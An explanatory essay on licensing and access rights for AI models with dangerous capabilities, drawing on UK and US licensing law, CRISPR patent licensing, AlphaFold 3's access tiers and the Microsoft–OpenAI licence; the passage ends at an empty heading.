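# Licensing and access rights for AI models with dangerous capabilities

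## What a licence to an AI model grants, and what the licensor keeps

A licence is permission from the owner of a technology (the licensor) for someone else (the licensee) to do things with it that the owner could otherwise forbid. *Licensing intellectual property*, a guide from the UK Intellectual Property Office, uses the same central test: without the licence, the act would infringe the owner's rights. Inventors, publishers and software firms have long traded in such permissions, and developers of AI models now do too.

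A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file and suitable computers can run the model and change it. Some models have dangerous capabilities, which could materially help someone cause severe harm, chiefly through cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. One example is a model that finds flaws in software, since an engineer who wants to repair a flaw and an intruder who wants to exploit it ask for much the same output. The developer of such a model has to decide who may run it, who may fine-tune it (train it further to change its behaviour or abilities), who may pass it on, and what powers to keep for itself. Licensing law has three established forms of grant, but they resolve fewer of these questions than their names suggest.

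### Exclusive, sole and non-exclusive grants

The UK government's *Intellectual Property Rights Guidance Note*, written for officials who buy from suppliers, distinguishes three forms of licence by who besides the licensee may use the technology. Under an exclusive licence, no one but the licensee may exploit the technology, not even the owner. A sole licence also goes to a single licensee, but the owner may still use the technology. Under a non-exclusive licence, the owner may both use the technology and license it to others.

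Under section 92 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an exclusive licence must be in writing, be signed by or for the copyright owner, and authorise the licensee "to the exclusion of all other persons, including the person granting the licence". Section 130 of the Patents Act 1977 has a matching rule for inventions, but also allows the licence to cover people the licensee authorises. Neither section mentions a sole licence. Under their wording, a sole licence is not exclusive, because the owner can still use the work or invention.

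Under both sections, a licence can be exclusive for a single right rather than the whole technology, so an owner can grant several exclusive licences under one patent. According to the official commentary on *Section 67* of the Patents Act, one company might hold the exclusive right to manufacture an invention and another the exclusive right to use it. In 2022 the Court of Appeal supported much narrower divisions, such as separate licences for different dosage regimes.

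A licence labelled "exclusive" may not be exclusive in law. HSF Kramer's *Exclusive licences key takeaways from Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) summarises a recent English judgment on this. Getty, a picture agency, sued the developer of an image-generating model. For photographs that Getty held on licence, its right to sue depended on whether the licences were exclusive. The judge examined 14 sample licences and found that seven were. Licences failed where they granted rights to more than one entity, because English law allows an exclusive licence to only one person, and companies under common control still count as several. Two later agreements passed because they let Getty sublicense to its affiliates, which supported reading the licence as granted to one company. An AI developer that grants "exclusive" rights to a customer and all its subsidiaries could find that the licence is not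 exclusive for the same reason.

American usage is looser. Some of Getty's licences fell under New York law, which allows an owner and a licensee to share a licence and still call it exclusive. Contreras (2022), in the US textbook chapter *Exclusive Licenses*, draws the distinction much as the British guidance does, using "sole" when the licensor carries on using the technology. But he also reproduces a 1944 appeal ruling on ice-tray patents that used the terms differently. The court treated General Motors as an exclusive licensee even though Westinghouse already held a non-exclusive licence. It used "sole" for the only licensee in existence, and "exclusive" for a licence that bound the owner not to add to or enlarge the others. The confusion has practical consequences. IP Tech Knowledgy's *A Sole License and an Exclusive License Are Not the Same* warns that licensors often fail to realise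 that an exclusive grant shuts them out of their own technology.

An earlier licence can also invalidate a later exclusive one. Contreras describes how Duncan, owner of the "Yo-Yo" trade mark, sold a toymaker an exclusive licence in 1955 while a 1948 licence to other companies was still in force. A federal appeals court held the 1955 licence invalid. A model developer with existing licensees would have to disclose or end their rights before it could safely sell exclusivity over the same rights.

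### Who may sue an infringer

The form of the grant matters most directly when a third party copies the technology without permission, because it affects who can sue. In England, an exclusive licensee of copyright has rights alongside the owner's and can bring the claim. An exclusive licensee of a patent can also sue, but it must make the owner a party to the case.

Other licensees have a much narrower right to sue. In copyright, Parliament's provision *Certain infringements actionable by a non-exclusive licensee* (2003) lets them sue only if a signed written licence expressly grants that right and the infringement is directly connected to something they had already done under the licence. The provision applies to any licence over a right that the owner can still exercise, which on its face includes a sole licence. In patent law, section 67 limits the right to sue to the owner and the exclusive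 licensee.

Under US patent law, a licensee's right to sue depends on what the licence grants. Levine, Liro and Smith explain that an exclusive licensee with "all substantial rights" in a patent may sue alone, an exclusive licensee with less must bring the owner in as co-plaintiff, and a non-exclusive licensee may not sue at all. The licensee must prove which rights it holds, as vLex's *Assignment Agreements* notes. The law firm Finnegan describes a case in which the judge dismissed a licensee's suit because the licensee had not shown that it held enough rights. The owner, Ryujin, had restricted the licensee's power to assign, enforce or abandon the patent, and had kept both its own right to use the invention and a substantial share of any money won in court.

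A developer worried about misuse will want to keep a good deal of control over its model, and the more it keeps, the more the job of pursuing infringers stays with it. But the developer may not have to do that job. Contreras finds that US courts have been reluctant to make licensors protect or enforce their rights for a licensee's benefit unless the contract requires it. A licensee that wants the developer to pursue people trading in stolen copies should therefore get that promise in writing.

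The rights that a licence grants and those that the licensor keeps concern the market for the technology. An infringement suit protects the owner and the licensee from unauthorised competitors, but it does not give a hospital a claim if an intruder uses the model to break into its network.

### Licences, terms of service and government permits

People use "permission" for three quite different arrangements. The first is the intellectual property licence described so far. It presupposes that the licensor owns a right that the licensee would otherwise infringe. In some places, the licensor may not own such a right in model weights. It is also disputed whether licence terms on weights can be enforced.

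Under hosted access, a customer uses a model over a network and usually agrees to terms of service instead of a licence to the weights. The weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and the customer sends requests and receives answers. If the customer breaks the terms, the developer can close the account without first proving infringement in court.

A government permit is separate from the contract between a developer and a licensee. An export licence, for example, is a state's permission to transfer a controlled item, and no clause between two companies can replace it. The Intellectual Property Office's guide begins with a reminder to check which acquisitions fall under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. A company with a valid licence from the developer may still break the law by acting on it without a required permit. A government permit also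 does not oblige a developer to supply anything.

### Why possession of the weights matters more than the label

A customer with a copy of a model's weights can do more with the model in practice than one who reaches it only through the developer's servers. This is true even if the first has a modest non-exclusive licence and the second has an exclusive one, which is the stronger right on paper. The customer with the weights can run the model unobserved, retrain it, and keep using it after the licence ends. Doing so may be unlawful, but someone has to discover it and then act on it.

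*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a model as both information, because people can copy the file, and a tool. Structured access lets people use the tool without giving them the information they would need to rebuild or alter it. Shevlane divides the necessary controls into two groups. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what, through limits built into the software or procedures such as vetting customers. Modification and reproduction controls prevent users from getting round the use controls by changing the model or making their own.

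Someone who downloads a model can retrain it until it regains an ability that the developer deliberately left out, and can give the file to someone the developer would have refused. The developer cannot take the file back if the risks turn out worse than expected. Shevlane gives the chatbot DialoGPT as an example of a failed compromise. The Microsoft researchers who built it worried about its offensive outputs, so they published the model but withheld the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could do nothing without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use the model without limits. No intermediate amount of information would have allowed only the good uses.

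Hosting still leaves risks, because thieves may take weights from a server and a user who obeys every technical limit can still misuse an answer. Another objection is political: structured access concentrates power in the companies that run the servers. Shevlane replies that developers could hand access decisions to other bodies or that governments could regulate them. This is a fair reply, but somebody would have to build those institutions. He leaves legal licences out of his analysis but says developers could use them alongside technical controls. Combining the two seems right, because a contract defines what the licensee may do but does not determine whether anyone can prevent other uses.

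When access comes in degrees, someone has to decide how much each group gets. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, divide this decision into which parts of the model to offer (such as its weights or code), what style of access to allow (sampling outputs, inspecting, fine-tuning, modifying), and which group receives it. A single developer might let a government safety institute examine the weights, let trusted researchers fine-tune through a hosted service, and give the public a chat interface.

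Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, propose that companies publish their rules for model access decisions as "Responsible Access Policies". At a minimum, a policy would set out how the company tests a model's abilities under each style of access, how it assesses the risks from each category of user, and under what conditions it commits in advance to grant or withdraw access. They criticise the safety frameworks of the time, noting that OpenAI's mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but had no criteria for who counted as one. They urge the most caution over downloadable weights, because no later policy can reverse the release.

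Kembery and Reed's proposal is untested. They say that evidence on the risks and benefits of different kinds of access is generally lacking, and they warn that too much restriction also has drawbacks, such as delayed safety research. A published policy is weaker than a contract term in one respect, because the company that wrote it can normally change it.

### The rights a model licence can grant

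A licence to "use" a model is too vague, because "use" may involve at least five permissions, and a developer can grant some without the others.

The narrowest right a licence can grant is to run the model for the licensee's own work. The right to offer the model to others is broader, because the licensee's customers then use it through a product that the developer may never see, under terms that the developer did not write. Fine-tuning, or further training, can add skills or remove safeguards. A developer that hosts the model can permit fine-tuning and still refuse particular changes. If it has handed over the weights, it can forbid those changes in the licence but cannot prevent them.

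A licensee can also put many questions to a strong model, collect the answers and train a weaker model on them, and so acquire part of the strong model's ability without holding its weights. Developers often forbid this by contract. The prohibition binds the customer who agreed to it, but ordinarily not a third party who finds the collected answers elsewhere.

The last permission is the right to sublicense, or pass permission to a third party. The licensee then takes over part of the developer's job of deciding who gets access. If the contract doesn't specify who qualifies, the developer may have carefully vetted one company only to let it vet all the others.

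### The rights a licensor can keep

Retained rights are those the licensor holds back from the grant or can exercise after it. The most basic is the right to use its own model. A developer that grants an exclusive licence without reserving any rights may bar itself from running the model, even to test its safety. It can avoid this by reserving a defined use. In the Getty case, the judge read a disputed clause as a list of rights the licensor retained, and held that an exclusive licence need not cover all of an owner's rights. But if the developer reserves the same use it has licensed, the licence is in substance a sole licence.

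The carve-out needs precise wording. Contreras gives the example of Victor Vroom, a Yale professor who licensed his management-training materials exclusively to a company but kept the right to use them in his "own teaching and private consultation work". He used them to teach groups of executives on university campuses. The courts found "teaching" ambiguous, looked at the negotiations, and decided that it covered only the teaching of enrolled undergraduate and graduate students. The term "safety research" in a model licence would be at least as easy to dispute.

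A field-of-use limit restricts the licence to a purpose or sector, such as defensive testing of the licensee's own networks. To check compliance, the developer needs monitoring or an audit right. Monitoring means examining use as it happens, which is practical when requests pass through the developer's servers. An audit right lets the developer inspect the licensee's records or systems afterwards, so it can also cover weights held on the licensee's machines, provided the licensee keeps honest records.

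Suspension stops access temporarily, usually while someone investigates, and termination ends the permission for good. The UK *Guidance Note* advises readers to look out for the words "irrevocable" and "perpetual", and to check what happens to the right of use when the agreement ends. Its example is stock that a licensee has not yet sold. For a model, the equivalent would be copies of the weights and every fine-tuned version made from them. How well a duty to delete those works depends on how well compliance can be checked.

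A licensor may also keep the power to reduce the grant without ending it. Contreras describes exclusive licences that become non-exclusive when the licensee misses a sales or regulatory target, and EPLAW reports that an English judge accepted that an exclusive patent licence can contain a power of conversion. Such targets usually exist to make the licensee exploit the technology, and US courts often hold exclusive licensees to an implied duty of diligence even when the contract sets no targets. The developer of a dangerous model may instead want the licensee to hold back when a use looks unsafe, and would then do well to state in the licence that the licensee may or must do so.

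### Who answers for harm

A company may be accountable for a licensed model to the other party to the licence, to injured people and to the state. Contractual accountability means that a licensee that breaks a field-of-use limit answers to the developer. Civil liability allows injured people to claim compensation under rules such as negligence or product liability, even if they haven't signed a contract. Regulatory accountability allows the state to investigate, order changes or impose penalties under a statute.

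Companies allocate contractual risk between them through terms such as warranties, disclaimers and indemnities. A warranty is a promise that something is true, for instance that the developer tested the model in a stated way. If it is false, the other party has a claim. In a disclaimer, a party declines to make such a promise, as when a developer supplies a model "as is" without promising that it is safe or fit for a purpose. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses if a specified event happens, such as a claim by someone harmed by the licensee's customers.

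None of these terms removes the injured person's claim. An indemnity from the licensee may reimburse the developer after it has paid, but only if the licensee has the money, and a disclaimer between two companies does not ordinarily bind anyone outside their contract. A regulator may also pursue the company that has the statutory duty, whatever the parties agreed about who pays.

### An invented example

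Suppose a developer has a model that finds flaws in software, and two security firms want to use it to test their clients' systems. The developer could grant one firm an exclusive licence and reserve no use for itself, or grant both firms non-exclusive licences. In either case, the licence covers running the model, offering it to clients and fine-tuning it. The example assumes that English law applies and that copyright protects the model.

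| | Exclusive licence to the security firm | Sole licence to the security firm | Non-exclusive licences to both firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may deploy the model | The security firm | The security firm and the developer | Both firms and the developer |
| Who may fine-tune it | The security firm | The security firm and the developer | Both firms and the developer |
| Who may sue someone who copies it without permission | The security firm and the developer | The developer; the security firm only if it meets the conditions for non-exclusive licensees | The developer; each firm only if it meets the same conditions |
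| Who can stop misuse if the developer hosts the model | The developer, under reserved powers to monitor and suspend; the security firm for its own clients | The same | The developer for both firms; each firm for its own clients |
| Who can stop misuse if the developer has delivered the weights | The security firm; the developer only by ending the licence and going to court | The same | Each firm for its own copy; the developer only by ending that firm's licence and going to court |

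The answers in the top rows depend on the form of the grant, while those in the bottom two depend mostly on where the weights are held. Exclusivity reduces the number of licensees to watch, which is a real advantage when each would hold a copy. But under the exclusive licence, the second firm has to ask the security firm for access rather than the developer, and if the licence allows sublicensing, the developer may have no say in the decision.

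Suppose an employee of one of the security firm's clients uses the model to break into a hospital. The client has broken its agreement with the security firm. If the security firm promised the developer that it would vet its clients and did not, the developer has a contractual claim against it, perhaps with an indemnity. The hospital has no contract with any of them, but it can sue the intruder and may try to show that the client, the security firm or the developer was careless. A regulator may also investigate whether any of them breached a statutory duty. The developer's position depends partly on what it kept. If it hosted the model, it had records of the requests and the power to cut them off, and the hospital's lawyers would ask why it did not use either. If it delivered the weights, it could truthfully say that it had not seen the requests, but it would have to defend its decision to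 hand the weights over.

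## Dividing a technology by field of use: CRISPR patents and AlphaFold 3

The owner of a technology can license one use exclusively, license another non-exclusively, and refuse to license a third to anyone. The Broad Institute, a non-profit research centre in Massachusetts, has done all three with its patents on CRISPR, a laboratory tool for disabling, replacing or inserting chosen pieces of DNA. Google DeepMind later divided access to AlphaFold 3, an AI model that predicts the shapes of biological molecules, in a broadly similar way. The Broad wrote some of its limits to prevent hazardous uses, but it is less clear that DeepMind did. DeepMind also has much less legal power than the Broad over people who build the same technology themselves.

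### How the Broad divides its patents

The Broad Institute licenses its CRISPR patents widely for most purposes. Under the terms in its *Licensing gene editing systems*, universities, non-profits and government agencies need no written licence for their own research. Companies can get non-exclusive licences for research tools, agriculture, animal health and manufacturing. The Broad has signed more than 200 non-exclusive licences since 2014.

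The Broad makes an exception for human therapeutics, where it grants exclusive rights to a "primary licensee" because companies often want protection from competitors before they pay for clinical trials (McGuire, 2016, *Broad Institute keeps CRISPR tools open*, Nature). The primary licensee for CRISPR-Cas9, the best-known version of the tool, is Editas Medicine, which received the therapeutic rights in 2014. The Broad and its partners, Harvard and MIT, reserved access to certain therapeutic targets to develop themselves and to license later.

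The Broad licenses nobody to edit the human germline, meaning eggs, sperm and embryos, where a change passes to later generations.

### What happens to the genes that Editas leaves idle

One company cannot work on every human gene, and a plain exclusive licence would let it block others from genes it never intended to study. The Broad Institute addresses this with a policy it calls "inclusive innovation". An outside company that wants to work on a particular gene submits a genuine development plan. The primary licensee then has a fixed period to show that it is already working on the gene, or to commit money and start a programme. If it does neither, the Broad and its partners may license the patents to the outside company for use on that gene. When the Broad joined talks on a shared pool of CRISPR patents, it said that outside companies could apply only after the primary licensee had had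 two years of exclusive use, and that this period had already ended for Cas9.

The policy resembles the clauses that turn an exclusive licence into a non-exclusive one when the licensee misses a target, but it applies gene by gene and only when a rival makes a request. It is also laborious to draft. In Editas Medicine's *Cpf1 License Agreement* (2016), which covers a second CRISPR enzyme, the clause granting the licence takes up about a page and the clause on inclusive innovation takes up about sixteen.

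An outsider still negotiates from a weak position. Its application alerts the primary licensee to a promising gene, and the primary licensee can then start its own programme. Even if the primary licensee declines, the Broad promises only that the rights "may be available". The Broad's description of the policy doesn't include the number of outsiders who have obtained rights to a gene this way, so it is hard to tell how much the policy has widened access.

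### Bans on hazardous uses

In September 2016 the Broad licensed its CRISPR patents to Monsanto, the seed company, for agriculture. The licence was non-exclusive, as Scientific American reported, and it excluded three uses. The Broad's chief business officer, Rozen, in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*, published the wording and the reasons:

- **Gene drives.** A gene drive spreads an altered gene through a whole wild species. It might stop mosquitoes carrying malaria, but it could also disrupt ecosystems. The Broad bans this use outright.
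- **Sterile seeds.** A company could use them to force farmers to buy new seed every year. The ban does not cover work on plants that are sterile by nature.
- **Tobacco.** The Broad did not want its tools to increase smoking. Licensees may still use tobacco as a laboratory plant in research that is not aimed at selling tobacco, and may use it to manufacture other products, such as therapeutic proteins.

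Under its licence, Editas agreed not to modify human germ cells or embryos for any purpose, and not to modify animal cells to create organs for transplant into people.

Any licensor might write field-of-use limits like these, but a licensor ordinarily withholds a field so that it can license it to somebody else. The Broad instead withheld gene drives so that no agricultural licensee would make them.

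Such a ban has legal force because a licensee that works outside its permitted field is using the invention without permission. The Broad could therefore sue Monsanto for infringement as well as breach of contract. If an unlawful gene drive damaged a farmer's land, the farmer would still have to rely on negligence law or a regulator. Rozen notes that several US federal agencies already oversee many of the issues, and says the Broad wanted explicit restrictions in its licences as well.

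### The argument for ethical licences

*The rise of the ethical license* (Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, 2017) presents the Monsanto licence as a model for other inventors. Governments and scientific bodies take years to agree on rules for a new technology, and until then people can use it with few legal constraints. A patent owner can impose restrictions alone and immediately. Because the owner often developed the technology, it may foresee troubling uses before anyone else. Courts will enforce a licence term, unlike most professional guidelines. The owner can also draft a narrow restriction, as the Broad did with tobacco, while a statute might ban too much. The restriction ends when the patent expires, after society has had time to decide for itself.

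Guerrini and colleagues add that licensees will accept such terms more readily than rules imposed from outside, because the affected parties negotiated the terms. This is their least convincing point, since the parties to the Monsanto licence were the Broad and Monsanto, and Guerrini and colleagues themselves describe the public as absent from the negotiations.

They concede several difficulties. A restricted licence is worth less, so an owner that needs the income may not want to restrict it. An owner that does restrict it makes moral judgements about communities it does not represent. And where several institutions hold patents on related inventions, their terms may conflict, or one may license a use that the others have refused. They therefore want licensors to publish their restrictions and the reasons for them, and they see private licences as a complement to public regulation, not a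 replacement.

The Broad has partly dealt with the problem of conflicting terms by licensing jointly. DuPont Pioneer, another seed company, controlled further CRISPR patents that agricultural users needed. The two now offer a combined non-exclusive licence with the same three bans, according to the Broad Institute's *Removing a major CRISPR licensing roadblock in agriculture*. The Broad reached a similar arrangement with Merck for research uses. Bionity's *Merck and Broad Institute Announce CRISPR License Framework to Encourage Innovation* reports that this framework excludes clinical editing of the human germline, but that each organisation can still grant licences outside it.

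The bans have other gaps. The Broad put the gene-drive ban in its agricultural licences, but university laboratories need no written licence and so have not signed one. Guerrini and colleagues describe a plan by Kevin Esvelt, an MIT scientist, to deal with academics directly by enforcing gene-drive patents against researchers who use the technology without disclosing their plans and safety issues. Patents also apply country by country. At the time of the patent-pool talks, the Broad and its partners counted 22 key CRISPR-Cas9 patents in the United States and Europe, which give them no claim over work done elsewhere. The University of California was meanwhile challenging the Broad's ownership of its patents. If the Broad had lost them, it could no longer have enforced the bans against anyone who had not signed a contract.

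A ban's effectiveness is also hard to judge until a licensee badly wants to do what it forbids. Monsanto may have given up little when it accepted the restriction on sterile seeds, because nobody had deployed them commercially, although the idea was more than 30 years old. Guerrini and colleagues report no case in which a licensor enforced an ethical restriction in court.

### When the exclusive licensee becomes the licensor

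A different criticism concerns the therapeutic field. Contreras and Sherkow (2017), in *CRISPR, Surrogate Licensing, and Scientific Discovery*, observe that each of the main CRISPR patent holders gave exclusive rights over human therapeutics to a company it had formed with one of its principal researchers. They call such a company a "surrogate" because the university leaves it to license the patents as well as develop products from them. They warn that this arrangement could create a bottleneck in the search for new treatments.

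Editas Medicine openly performs this role, offering exclusive and non-exclusive sublicences to any firm that wants to use Cas9 or Cas12a (the later name for Cpf1) in human medicines (*Business Development and Partnering*). These firms have to deal with a company that may also be a competitor. Sherkow and Contreras (2018) describe a tension between universities, which exist to produce and disclose knowledge, and surrogates, which exist to make money from it. The S.J. Quinney College of Law's *New research explores impact of broadening CRISPR patents* (2017) reported Contreras's proposal that universities open their CRISPR licences to more of the drug industry.

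The bottleneck was a prediction. Inclusive innovation lets outsiders obtain rights to use the technology on genes that Editas does not want, without going through Editas, but it does not help a firm that wants a gene Editas is already pursuing.

Surrogate licensing also affects who controls hazardous uses. Editas cannot sublicense embryo editing because it never received that right, so the Broad's outright bans still apply to Editas's sublicensees. The bans do not settle decisions that the Broad left open, and a surrogate that vets its own sublicensees earns money from each one it approves. The owner of a dangerous AI model would therefore benefit from reserving a veto over sublicensees.

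### Who may use AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins, DNA, RNA and smaller molecules fit together. DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, its drug-discovery spin-off. When the two companies announced the model in May 2024, they released neither the weights nor the code. Scientists could use it only through a free website, AlphaFold Server, which offered most of the model's capabilities, according to Isomorphic Labs' *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules*.

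*AlphaFold Server*, a training guide from the European Bioinformatics Institute, lists the conditions for using the server. Individuals and non-commercial organisations may use it for non-commercial work after registering with a Google account, and each user can run 30 predictions a day. The server accepts only small molecules from a fixed list of biologically common ones. Users may not feed its results into docking or screening software, which tests candidate compounds against a protein, or use them to train a similar model. A drug company would need to examine many new compounds, so these limits exclude much of what it would want to do.

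Many scientists objected that they could not reproduce the published results without the code. DeepMind then promised to release it within six months, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, which reprints part of a Nature report. DeepMind published the code on 11 November 2024. It also made the weights available for non-commercial use, as The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) explains.

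Researchers who want the weights of Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* must submit a form with their name, country, organisation and work email address. Universities, research institutes, charities, government bodies and journalism organisations may apply, and approval is "at Google's sole discretion". Successful applicants may share the weights only within their organisation. They may not use the weights or the results for commercial activity, including research on behalf of a company, and may not train a rival model on the results. Each copy of the weights contains an identifier unique to the request, which may deter leaks because Google could trace a leaked copy to the applicant who received it.

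According to its README, the code for Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* is now under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, although the request form still refers to an earlier non-commercial licence. The weights remain under separate terms.

| | AlphaFold Server | Weights | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Individuals and non-commercial organisations | Non-commercial organisations that Google approves | Anyone |
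| Commercial use | No | No | Yes |
| What the user can do | Run a daily quota of predictions with listed molecules | Run the model on the organisation's own computers | Study and adapt the code, but make no predictions without weights |
| How Google can stop a user | Refuse the job or close the account | Refuse the request; after delivery, enforce the terms | Enforce the Apache licence, which imposes few limits |

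Isomorphic uses AlphaFold 3 to discover drugs. Whatever the terms of its contract with Google, outsiders are in much the same position as if Isomorphic held an exclusive licence for commercial drug design. The Broad gave competitors a procedure for requesting genes that Editas was not working on, but Google's public terms for the AlphaFold 3 weights offer commercial applicants no comparable procedure.

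The terms also put the risk on users. Google supplies the model "as is", and its README states that users are solely responsible for deciding whether their use is appropriate.

### Was the reason biosecurity or commerce?

Two explanations for the limits circulated in 2024, one about biosecurity and one commercial. Nature had published the AlphaFold 3 paper without the code, despite its own policy on sharing. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst* reported that Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, said the journal considers several factors in such decisions, including "the potential implications for biosecurity". DeepMind gave the commercial reason, telling a Nature reporter that it had to balance scientific access against "not compromising Isomorphic". A critical essay in Undark, also published by the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology as *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*,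 quotes that remark and points out that DeepMind never explicitly gave biosecurity as a reason for limiting access.

DeepMind had argued that the model was safe to release. In May 2024, DeepMind's Griffin, Howard and colleagues concluded in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* that it caused no "material uplift in risk" compared with other structure-prediction tools already available. They reasoned that AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure of a molecule the user already has in mind and cannot design a new one, and that the public Protein Data Bank already holds structures from viruses and other pathogens. DeepMind had consulted more than 50 experts in fields from virology to national security. John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold work, also cited these consultations when he discussed the model's marginal risk with Fortune (2024).

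If that assessment is right, biosecurity cannot explain much of the restriction. The detailed terms also support this conclusion. The request form highlights bans on commercial use, training competing models and sharing the weights, and none of these separates dangerous experiments from harmless ones. Under these terms, a university researcher studying a lethal virus may qualify for the weights, while a company designing a heart drug may not.

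The assessment has weaknesses. DeepMind was judging its own product, and Griffin and colleagues describe the process but do not report individual experts' conclusions or any experimental results. The assessment also measured risk relative to tools already available, so a new model could pass if it was only slightly more dangerous than the last, even if a series of such releases adds up to a large increase in risk.

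DeepMind's one real biosecurity measure was to block a small number of viral protein sequences on the server. Griffin and colleagues present this as a trial of screening methods for more powerful future models, not as something AlphaFold 3 itself required.

Commercial reasons appear to have grown more important since then. In February 2026 Isomorphic announced a stronger system, its Drug Design Engine, and kept it to itself, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’*. Isomorphic Labs (2026) claims that the engine is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how proteins bind small molecules. Five months later the two companies published Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026), which sets out plans to prevent misuse and to give trusted researchers access to DeepMind's latest systems for work on vaccines and other countermeasures. Isomorphic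 also offers to use its engine for governments and non-profit organisations during outbreaks. Selective access can keep a tool away from both dangerous users and competitors, so an outsider cannot easily tell which aim matters more.

### Independent builders

The difference between a patent and a licence on weights matters most when someone builds the technology without the owner's help. A company that independently develops a patented CRISPR method still needs the patent owner's permission to use it, with narrow exceptions. AlphaFold 3's terms, by contrast, bind only people who accept them. If copyright protects the weights at all, it stops others from copying them, but not from training a new model that does the same job.

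Other teams had most of what they needed to do that. DeepMind had described its method in Nature, and the Protein Data Bank's experimentally determined structures are free for commercial use. The terms ban using AlphaFold 3's predictions to train rival models, but this does not apply to a team that never accepted the terms and trained on the experimental data.

Several teams have built models similar to AlphaFold 3. Scientists at MIT developed Boltz-2, an open-source model, and models of this type have come close to matching AlphaFold 3, according to Briefly's *'An AlphaFold 4'*, an extract from the same report on Isomorphic's new engine. Open-source licences, in the usual sense of the term, permit commercial use, so a drug company that cannot get AlphaFold 3's weights can use Boltz-2 instead. CBIRT, a bioinformatics news site, also lists Chai-1 from Chai Discovery, versions by the Chinese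 firms Baidu and ByteDance, and an unrestricted but less capable one by Ligo Biosciences. It says DeepMind's initial refusal to release the code prompted this work. That is plausible, though other teams would probably have imitated such a useful model anyway.

By August 2026 DeepMind had dissolved its dedicated AlphaFold team. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* quotes the computational biologist John Moult, who doubted that this would slow the field "because other people are now doing it, too". DeepMind had kept control of its own copy of the technology, and Isomorphic may have gained a useful head start. But if AlphaFold 3 had been dangerous, its licence would not have let DeepMind control how people used the reproductions.

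An AI developer might try to get the Broad's wider reach by patenting its methods. It would have to persuade a patent office that the method was a patentable invention, and describe it publicly in the application. To enforce the patent, it would have to prove that a rival had used the method in a training run on private computers. A patent also only gives its owner the right to sue, whereas DeepMind could block a request on its server before anyone saw the answer.

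### Safeguards on biological models

That advantage lasts only while the model stays on the server. The viral sequence block applied only to requests sent through AlphaFold Server, so it does not affect researchers who run the weights on a university computer or people who use Boltz-2 or Chai-1. Each team that trains a model decides for itself whether to add safeguards.

It is also unclear what a good filter should block. Griffin and colleagues call the screening of biological requests an open research problem and say that experts still need to agree on which sequences should cause concern. Vaccine researchers study the same viral proteins that an attacker might, so a broad filter would obstruct defensive work. DeepMind kept its trial narrow for that reason.

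Screening DNA orders is another way to intervene. Someone who designs a harmful sequence usually needs to obtain the DNA, and members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of companies that make DNA to order, have committed to screening their customers' requests. They can do this regardless of which model produced the design or how that model was licensed. But Griffin and colleagues warn that AI design tools could produce sequences that current screening misses, and that laboratories may increasingly make their own DNA on benchtop machines. DeepMind is now trying to adapt SynthID, its method of watermarking AI output, so that DNA suppliers could recognise risky AI-generated sequences. This would work only if the model's developer had added the watermark and the user had not removed it.

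## Microsoft and OpenAI: from an exclusive licence to a non-exclusive one

AlphaFold 3's terms could not bind teams that built their own version, whereas OpenAI had difficulty with Microsoft, which had accepted its terms. OpenAI licensed its language models to Microsoft, which was also its largest investor and owned the computers on which OpenAI trained them. Both companies then sold products built on the same models. The licence that Microsoft announced in 2020 was exclusive, at least in name, and has been non-exclusive since April 2026. Between those dates, Microsoft tried GPT-4 on members of the public in India before the companies' joint safety board had approved it.

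### The 2020 licence

Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same deal in different words on 22 September 2020. Microsoft (2020) said it would "exclusively license" GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful language model, and build it into products for its own customers. OpenAI (2020) said it had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft "for their own products and services", without using the word "exclusive". It added that customers of its API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to a model over a network, would notice no change. Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would keep selling access this way, from servers in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* (2020) pointed out the tension between the exclusive licence and OpenAI's continued sale of access.

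A strictly exclusive licence would have required OpenAI to close its API. Because OpenAI kept selling access to GPT-3, the grant worked in part like a sole licence, which leaves the owner free to use its own technology.

Microsoft's licence may still have been exclusive in a narrower sense. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020), only Microsoft would get the model's underlying code, which allowed it to modify the model and embed it in other software. API customers could customise GPT-3 with OpenAI's tools and filters, but they never received the model. On this reading, Microsoft was the only licensee that could hold a copy, while OpenAI continued to sell hosted access. Neither announcement quotes the clause that would settle which reading is correct. In practice, only OpenAI and Microsoft could deploy GPT-3 and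 change it as they liked, and everyone else had to go through one of them.

### Money and servers

In January 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that Microsoft would invest several billion dollars more in the company. Microsoft's Azure would remain the exclusive cloud for all of OpenAI's research and products, so exclusivity also restricted OpenAI, which could not take its computing elsewhere. Customers could now reach the models through OpenAI's API or Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and Microsoft was also building them into its own software, such as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot.

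Fortune (2023), which had seen documents about the deal, wrote that OpenAI was in effect handing control to Microsoft until OpenAI had repaid the investment with a profit. "Control" may be too strong, because the arrangement Fortune described concerned money and OpenAI said that its non-profit parent still governed the company. But a licensor that depends on its licensee for money and computing power will find it hard to refuse the licensee's requests.

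Microsoft also had access to the weights, though only a few of its teams could see them and the code, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Lokmat Times. OpenAI could cut off its API users, but it was much less able to cut off Microsoft, which owned the servers.

### The October 2025 terms

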